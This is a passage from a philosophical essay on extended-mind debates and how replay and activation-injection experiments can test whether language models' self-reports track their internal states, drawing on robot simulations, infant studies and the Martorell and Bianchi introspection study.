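where I is the input from the sensors, σ turns the neuron's state into a firing rate between 0 and 1, and τ, w and θ are constants. Without changing input, a system with one variable can only settle down or run off in one direction. It can't oscillate, and chaos in a smooth system requires at least three variables. As expected, the isolated neuron quickly settled at a fixed value.

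When the two robots interacted, the neuron's activity oscillated without ever exactly repeating. To test for chaos, the researchers calculated its largest Lyapunov exponent, which measures how quickly two nearly identical starting points diverge. A positive value indicates chaos. The exponent was −0.414 for the isolated neuron and 0.091 for the neuron in the interacting robot. Neither robot could have supplied this rhythm to the other, because neither could produce it alone. When the researchers let the robots pass through each other instead of colliding, the activity settled down again.

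Froese and colleagues conclude that the interaction partly constitutes the neuron's activity. They quote the philosopher Anthony Chemero, who argues that the coupling-constitution fallacy is a fallacy only when the coupling is linear. On this view, two nonlinearly coupled systems form a single system that cannot be decomposed.

The simulation shows that the neuron's behaviour during interaction can't be predicted from its behaviour in isolation. It is less convincing as evidence that the interaction partly constitutes the neuron's activity rather than only causing it. The neuron follows the same equation in both conditions, and only the input I differs. If the researchers recorded that input and replayed it to an isolated neuron with the same starting state, the neuron would show the same irregular activity, although no other robot was there to respond. Adams and Aizawa could therefore say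 that a complicated cause had produced a complicated effect. The whole system also has eight changing quantities, which is more than enough for chaos to be possible. These are the state of each neuron, plus two position coordinates and a direction for each robot.

Froese and colleagues can answer the replay case because they don't count every influence on a system as part of it. To be included, a process must both affect and be affected by another process in the system. A recording affects the neuron but doesn't respond to it, so it remains outside. They apply this rule to an earlier simulation in which a regular external signal made a network of two neurons chaotic. The rule gives a principled answer to Hurley's question about what stops the spread, because the system ends where influence stops being mutual. The boundary is still broad, since it makes Eric and Harold one system for as long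 as they adjust to each other.

### Does experience happen at an instant?

Ned Block and Jesse Prinz made related objections to Noë's version of the view. Block argues that the state of a person's brain at a given moment is enough to determine what they experience then, and that the environment affects experience only by affecting the brain. Prinz says that evidence for Noë's view would be a case in which the environment and the experience change while the brain stays the same. He also cites the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, whose patients reported vivid experiences when he stimulated their brains with an electrode.

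Madary replies that these objections depend on what Hurley called temporal atomism, the idea that each instant of experience corresponds to the state of the brain at that instant. Experience takes time, and the process behind it includes loops that run through the body and the surroundings. Prinz proposes keeping a living brain fixed, but this is impossible because its activity never stops changing. Penfield's electrode disturbed activity that was already under way, so his results don't show that the activity at that spot was enough by itself to produce the experience.

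Madary is probably right that a snapshot of the brain is not enough, but Block could replace the snapshot with everything the brain does over a second or two. That would allow for time without going outside the skull. Madary concedes that a process can take more time without taking up more space, as when a neuron fires repeatedly. Similarly, the ongoing activity in Penfield's patients was in their brains, so it is a reason to look beyond the stimulated spot but not necessarily outside the head.

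Hurley held that perception and action depend on each other by their very nature. Ward, a sympathetic reader, argues in *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism* that the loops between sensory input and movement can't establish this by themselves, since Hurley herself warned against assuming that features of an underlying process carry over to the mental states it supports. On Ward's reading, Hurley's case depends largely on a separate argument about what it takes to have a unified point of view.

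Madary concludes only that the best models of perception include things outside the skull. He gives up the claim that those things are literally part of perception, because he finds no clear test for what that would mean. The philosopher Brie Gertler goes further and argues that no definition of "internal" sorts the theories correctly, so philosophers should drop the dispute.

An experimenter can accept either conclusion, because where we draw the line between internal and external doesn't determine whether two quantities have separate effects. In the linear equations above, calling y internal instead of external changes no predictions, and the input v still adds 0.67 to x.

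## Are language models coupled to their surroundings in a way that defeats these tests?

The objection from feedback applies much more to some uses of language models than to others. Nothing outside the model responds to it during a single forward pass, but an agent that edits files and searches the web keeps changing its own later inputs.

### One forward pass

Within a forward pass, each layer passes its results only to later layers, and attention draws only on the current and earlier positions in the text, so the output can't affect the activations that produced it. The weights also stay the same. If a researcher adds a vector for bread at layer 40, the activations in layers 1 to 39 don't change, and any difference in the later layers comes from the injection. The effect of a change can't be isolated this way with the two runners in the previous section, because a change in Eric's pace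 affects Harold's, which in turn affects Eric's.

The state and the prompt can still interact, but feedback doesn't stop a researcher from changing the state and seeing what happens.

Researchers can also copy a run by giving a second machine the same weights and tokens. This gives them an exact internal duplicate, which Hurley doubted would always be available for thought experiments about people. They can also save the activations partway through a text and continue from them a week later, whereas the activity of a living brain never stops.

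These duplicates remain exact only while their texts are the same, so their surroundings can differ only in ways that have not reached the text. Suppose two copies of a model receive the message "It's raining here", one from a user standing in the rain and the other from a user who is lying. Both copies are equally likely to give any particular answer, because the weather can affect what a model reports only through the words it receives.

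### The model's own text as input

Feedback begins when the model writes more than one token. A model in a gloomy state may write a gloomy sentence, which makes its later activations gloomier. This resembles the loop in which x and y raise each other, but the state and the text affect each other in alternating steps. After each token, the model does nothing until the software runs it again, and the software doesn't have to pass on the token the model produced. A researcher can therefore prefill the text, either keeping the words the same while changing the state or changing the words without injecting anything.

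Suppose an injection of gloom raises a model's rating of its own gloom from 2 to 6 when the model writes freely. If the researcher repeats the injection but has the model read the text from a normal run, the rating is 3. If the model reads the gloomy text without the injection, the rating is 5. The injection here would add 1 point directly and 3 points through the text. Ferrara's text-only control in the pain study measured the effect through the text.

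Clamping the text can itself affect the result. The altered sums in *Schrödinger's CoT*, for example, may have changed how the model used its reasoning. Text from another run of the same model is safer than text a researcher has edited, but text the model wrote under an injection may still be text it would be unlikely to write in a normal state. The researcher also needs many pairs of runs because the software picks tokens partly at random.

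### Ratings during a conversation

In a conversation, the text also depends on someone who reacts to the model. *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026), an early version of the *Don't Ask* study, used 40 ten-turn conversations in which Gemini 2.5 Flash played the user. Llama 3.2 3B's ratings of its happiness and other states correlated with probes of the same states at 0.40 to 0.76. The researchers concluded that such ratings were a viable way to track a model's internal state. The revised version, with 100 conversations for each of eight models, reaches almost the opposite conclusion.

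The probes cover happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness. To build the happiness probe, the researchers had each model answer neutral questions, such as what photosynthesis is, once when told to be happy and once when told to be sad. The difference between the two sets of activations gave them a direction. As a check, they steered the models both ways along each direction and asked another model which of the two resulting answers sounded happier, more interested and so on. It chose correctly 82% of the time in the median case.

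The rating is the average of the digits 0 to 9, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. The most likely digit varied too little to be useful.

After each of the model's replies, Martorell and Bianchi copied the conversation up to that point, added one question to the copy, recorded the answer and discarded the copy. The original conversation continued unchanged, so they could compare the same model at the same point with and without the question, which nobody can do with a person.

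The table shows averages over the eight models. The first two rows give the change in the rating, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in the probe's reading, after removing the average change over the course of a conversation. The last two rows show how far a question moved the reading, compared with the reading at the start of the model's next reply in the original conversation. These shifts are in standard deviations of the readings without a question.

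| | Happiness | Interest | Focus | Impulsiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Rating and state before the question** | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| **Rating and state after the question** | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| **Shift after a question about the state** | −2.81 | −5.27 | −1.10 | +2.96 |
| **Shift after a question about the length of the last reply** | −2.85 | −5.23 | −1.44 | +2.74 |

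The ratings hardly reflected the state before the question. They matched the state after it somewhat better, but the question had changed that state a lot. Asking how the model had felt while writing its last reply helped only slightly. Over ten turns, the average happiness rating rose by 0.70 points while the probe's reading of happiness fell.

Steering gave a similar result. When the researchers steered the whole conversation, including the question and the answer, from one end of a probe's direction to the other, the happiness rating rose by 2.1 points on average and the other ratings by about 1 point. In Llama 3.2 3B, steering only the model's last reply moved the probe's readings on that reply by 9 to 16 times their usual spread but barely changed the rating. Steering only the question and the start of the answer produced 68% to 104% of the effect of steering the whole conversation.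 This model's ratings therefore depend mostly on its state while it is being asked. Ferrara's models also almost never named an injected state when the injection covered only the earlier conversation.

Steering along random directions sometimes moved the rating at least as much as steering along the probe's direction, which weakens the steering evidence. In Llama 3.2 3B, for three of the four states, the probe's direction had a larger effect than any of 20 random directions. In the 1B model, this was true only for happiness, and for focus every random direction had a larger effect than the probe's.

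Martorell and Bianchi warn that asking about a state can change it, and cite research in which asking people to report an emotion changed their physical response to it. But the question about length, which had nothing to do with feelings, moved the readings just as far. Both questions told the model to reply with only a number, while the comparison reading was taken just before a reply of several sentences. Much of the shift may therefore reflect the kind of answer the model was about to give. Martorell and Bianchi used one template for every question and acknowledge that other formats might give different results. Asking for a description in words would be a useful comparison.

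The question doesn't change the stored activations for the earlier conversation, so a model could in principle report its earlier state accurately even after the question had changed its present one. The researchers found no strong evidence that their models did so. Larger models did no better, although the largest had only 27 billion parameters.

### Live and replayed partners

Martorell and Bianchi discarded each question, so their study can't show how asking it would have affected the rest of the conversation. It also doesn't show whether the model's behaviour depended on having a user who responded to it. Psychologists test for this kind of dependence by replacing a live partner with a recording.

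Terrace, Bigelow and Beebe (2022), in *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, describe how this works with infants. A mother and baby interact over closed-circuit television, and then the baby sees a recording of the mother from a few minutes before. Her smiles and voice are the same, but she is no longer responding to what the baby does. In 1985, Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen reported that babies of 6 to 12 weeks became upset during the recording.

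Critics suggested that the babies had simply become fussier as the session went on. Nadel, Carchon and colleagues (1999), in *Expectancies for social contingency in 2‐month‐olds*, answered this by switching from live video to a recording and back to live video, without a visible break. The two-month-olds smiled less, looked at their mothers less and frowned more during the recording. When the live video returned, seven of the ten babies showed more positive and less negative behaviour, which growing fussiness can't explain. Ten babies is a small sample, but later studies reviewed by Terrace and colleagues also find that infants react to the recording, reliably by four months and sometimes earlier.

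A responsive partner can affect learning as well as mood. In another experiment in that review, nine-month-olds heard their mothers speak either in response to their babbling or in recordings that were not timed to it. Only the babies who got responses began to use their mothers' sound patterns.

An experiment with adults in a simpler setting shows how easy it is to misread such results. *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans* (Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami, 2014) builds on a task devised by Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart. Two people in separate places each move a cursor along an invisible line and feel a touch when it meets something. They can meet the other person's cursor, an object that stays still, or a "shadow" that copies the other person's movements at a fixed distance. The other person feels nothing when their shadow is touched. Each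 participant has to click when they think they have found the other person.

In the original experiment, most clicks were correct, even though neither person distinguished the other from the shadow. People were about as likely to click after touching the shadow as after touching the person. They succeeded because two people who are looking for each other both turn back when they touch, and so keep meeting, while the shadow's owner feels nothing and moves on.

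Froese and colleagues told 17 pairs to cooperate and allowed each person only one click per one-minute trial. The table gives their results.

| | Contacts | Clicks | Clicks per 100 contacts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Other person** | 28,996 | 338 | 1.17 |
| **Shadow** | 5,046 | 33 | 0.65 |
| **Still object** | 5,621 | 11 | 0.20 |

This time people did respond differently to the person and the shadow. But 73% of contacts were with the other person, so clicking at random moments of contact would have been right 73% of the time, compared with the participants' 88%. Most of their success could have come from how the pair moved, and the ability of individuals to recognise each other is needed to explain only the rest. Participants also reported a clearer sense of the other's presence when both clicked correctly than when only one did. The researchers conclude that the interaction itself was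 part of how people recognised each other. A sceptic could reply that mutual contact just gives each person better evidence.

### A replay test for an agent

The same approach can test an agent that uses tools. Suppose a model has to keep a server room at 20°C, and on every turn it sets a fan speed and then reads a thermometer. After 20 turns, a researcher asks the model to rate from 0 to 9 how much control it has over the temperature, then discards the question, as Martorell and Bianchi did. Because the room is a simulation, the researcher can save its state along with the model's weights and text, and start every condition from the same point.

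| | Fan settings | Temperatures | Model's activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Live** | Model chooses | Respond to the fan | Not altered |
| **Recorded temperatures** | Model chooses | Fixed | Not altered |
| **Full replay** | Fixed | Fixed | Not altered |
| **Full replay with injection** | Fixed | Fixed | Altered |
| **Live with injection** | Model chooses | Respond to the fan | Altered |

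The comparison between the first two conditions is like the experiments with infants. In the second condition, the thermometer shows temperatures from an earlier run whatever the model does. If the model gives itself a lower rating there, its report depends on whether the room responds. But anyone could reach the same conclusion by comparing the fan settings with the temperatures, so this dependence doesn't make the report introspective. Nadel and colleagues switched back and forth between conditions to rule out an effect of time. A researcher testing a model doesn't need to do this, because they can start both conditions from the same saved point.

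In the full replay, a fresh copy of the model receives the whole transcript, including the model's own earlier settings. The probabilities of each rating should match those in the live run, since the text and weights are the same. If they differ, the researcher has missed an input, such as a memory file missing from the log. A match means that the live interaction left no trace in the model beyond that text. The room's responses may still have made a difference, because they helped determine what was in the transcript.

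The fourth condition tests whether the report depends on an internal state. The researcher finds a direction that represents being in control and adds it while the model reads the question. Because the transcript stays the same, any change in the rating comes from the injection and can't have passed through the room. The change could still be a causal bypass, so the researcher should also ask the model about another agent's transcript under the same injection. In the last condition, the injection begins ten turns earlier and the model acts freely. A more confident model may change the fan speed less often, which changes the temperatures it then reads. To separate this effect from the direct one, the researcher would have to repeat the injection with the same timing in a full replay.

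Replay has two limits. A model in an altered state might never have chosen the settings in the transcript, so the fourth condition shows how it would report on that history but not how it would have behaved. Recorded temperatures also work in this example because almost any reading is plausible. A coding agent that asked for one file and received another would probably notice an error, and its report might change because of the error rather than because its tools had stopped responding.

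Better performance in the live condition can also be misleading. The model may keep the room at 20°C when the room responds to it and fail when the temperatures come from a recording, but a simple thermostat would do the same. As with the two people searching for each other, success may show only that the feedback loop works, without showing that either part represents the other.

Many real surroundings can't return to a saved point either. An agent can't take back an email once someone has read it. The researcher can still replay the transcript and alter the model's state, but can't find out what the person would have done if the agent had written something else. The objection from feedback does have force here, although it applies more to a state's total effect on a conversation than to its effect on a particular report. If an agent retrained itself as it worked, a full replay would also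 need a copy of the weights from each stage.

### What would an internal duplicate of an AI system be?

It is fairly clear what belongs to the model in the server room, but less clear when the model keeps notes or relies on a database. In a footnote to *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) ask whether two copies of a network on computers of different power are internal duplicates, and whether a database that the system regularly consults counts as internal or external. They don't answer either question.

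Copies of a model running on different computers are duplicates apart from rounding, even if one takes ten times as long. Speed matters only when the surroundings change in the meantime, as when someone edits a web page before a slow agent opens it.

An assistant with a database is like Otto with his notebook. Suppose the assistant keeps a file of facts about its user, and a researcher makes two copies of the assistant and its file. In one file, the researcher changes "allergic to peanuts" to "allergic to shellfish". O'Regan objected that writing different addresses would make Otto and his twin differ inside. That objection doesn't apply here because neither copy of the assistant wrote the change, so the two remain identical inside until one of them opens its file.

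Before then, both copies will answer any question about the user in the same way, so a guess about the allergy can't depend on which file they have. Once they open the files, the notes enter their contexts and their activations differ. This can be described in two ways. If the system is the network and its activations, the file is external, and the assistant learns of the allergy by reading about it. If the system is everything the user deals with, the file is part of its memory, and the two copies were never duplicates. Changing the file has the same effect on the answer under both descriptions, but the claim that a report depends on "something internal" is true only under the second.

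Under the rule from the robot study by Froese and colleagues, something is inside a system when the two influence each other. A file that the assistant both reads and writes is therefore inside, while an encyclopedia that it can only read is outside. The model's own written reasoning is also inside, since the model produces it and then depends on it. The user is inside too, for as long as the user and the model are talking. This rule may suit a study of how people and chatbots influence each other, but it works poorly for a study of self-reports, because a model that repeated what the user had just told it would be reporting on part of its own system. Lindsey's internality criterion, which excludes even the model's own text, suits such a study better.

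Duplicates also leave open what a model's words mean, which is Cappelen and Dever's main concern. They suggest that what GPT-3 means by "snow is white" might depend partly on how text was collected for Common Crawl, an archive of web pages used in its training. If so, the same sentence could mean different things when produced by two networks with identical weights but different histories. Injection and replay would give the same results for both networks, because these methods test what causes a sentence, not what it refers to.
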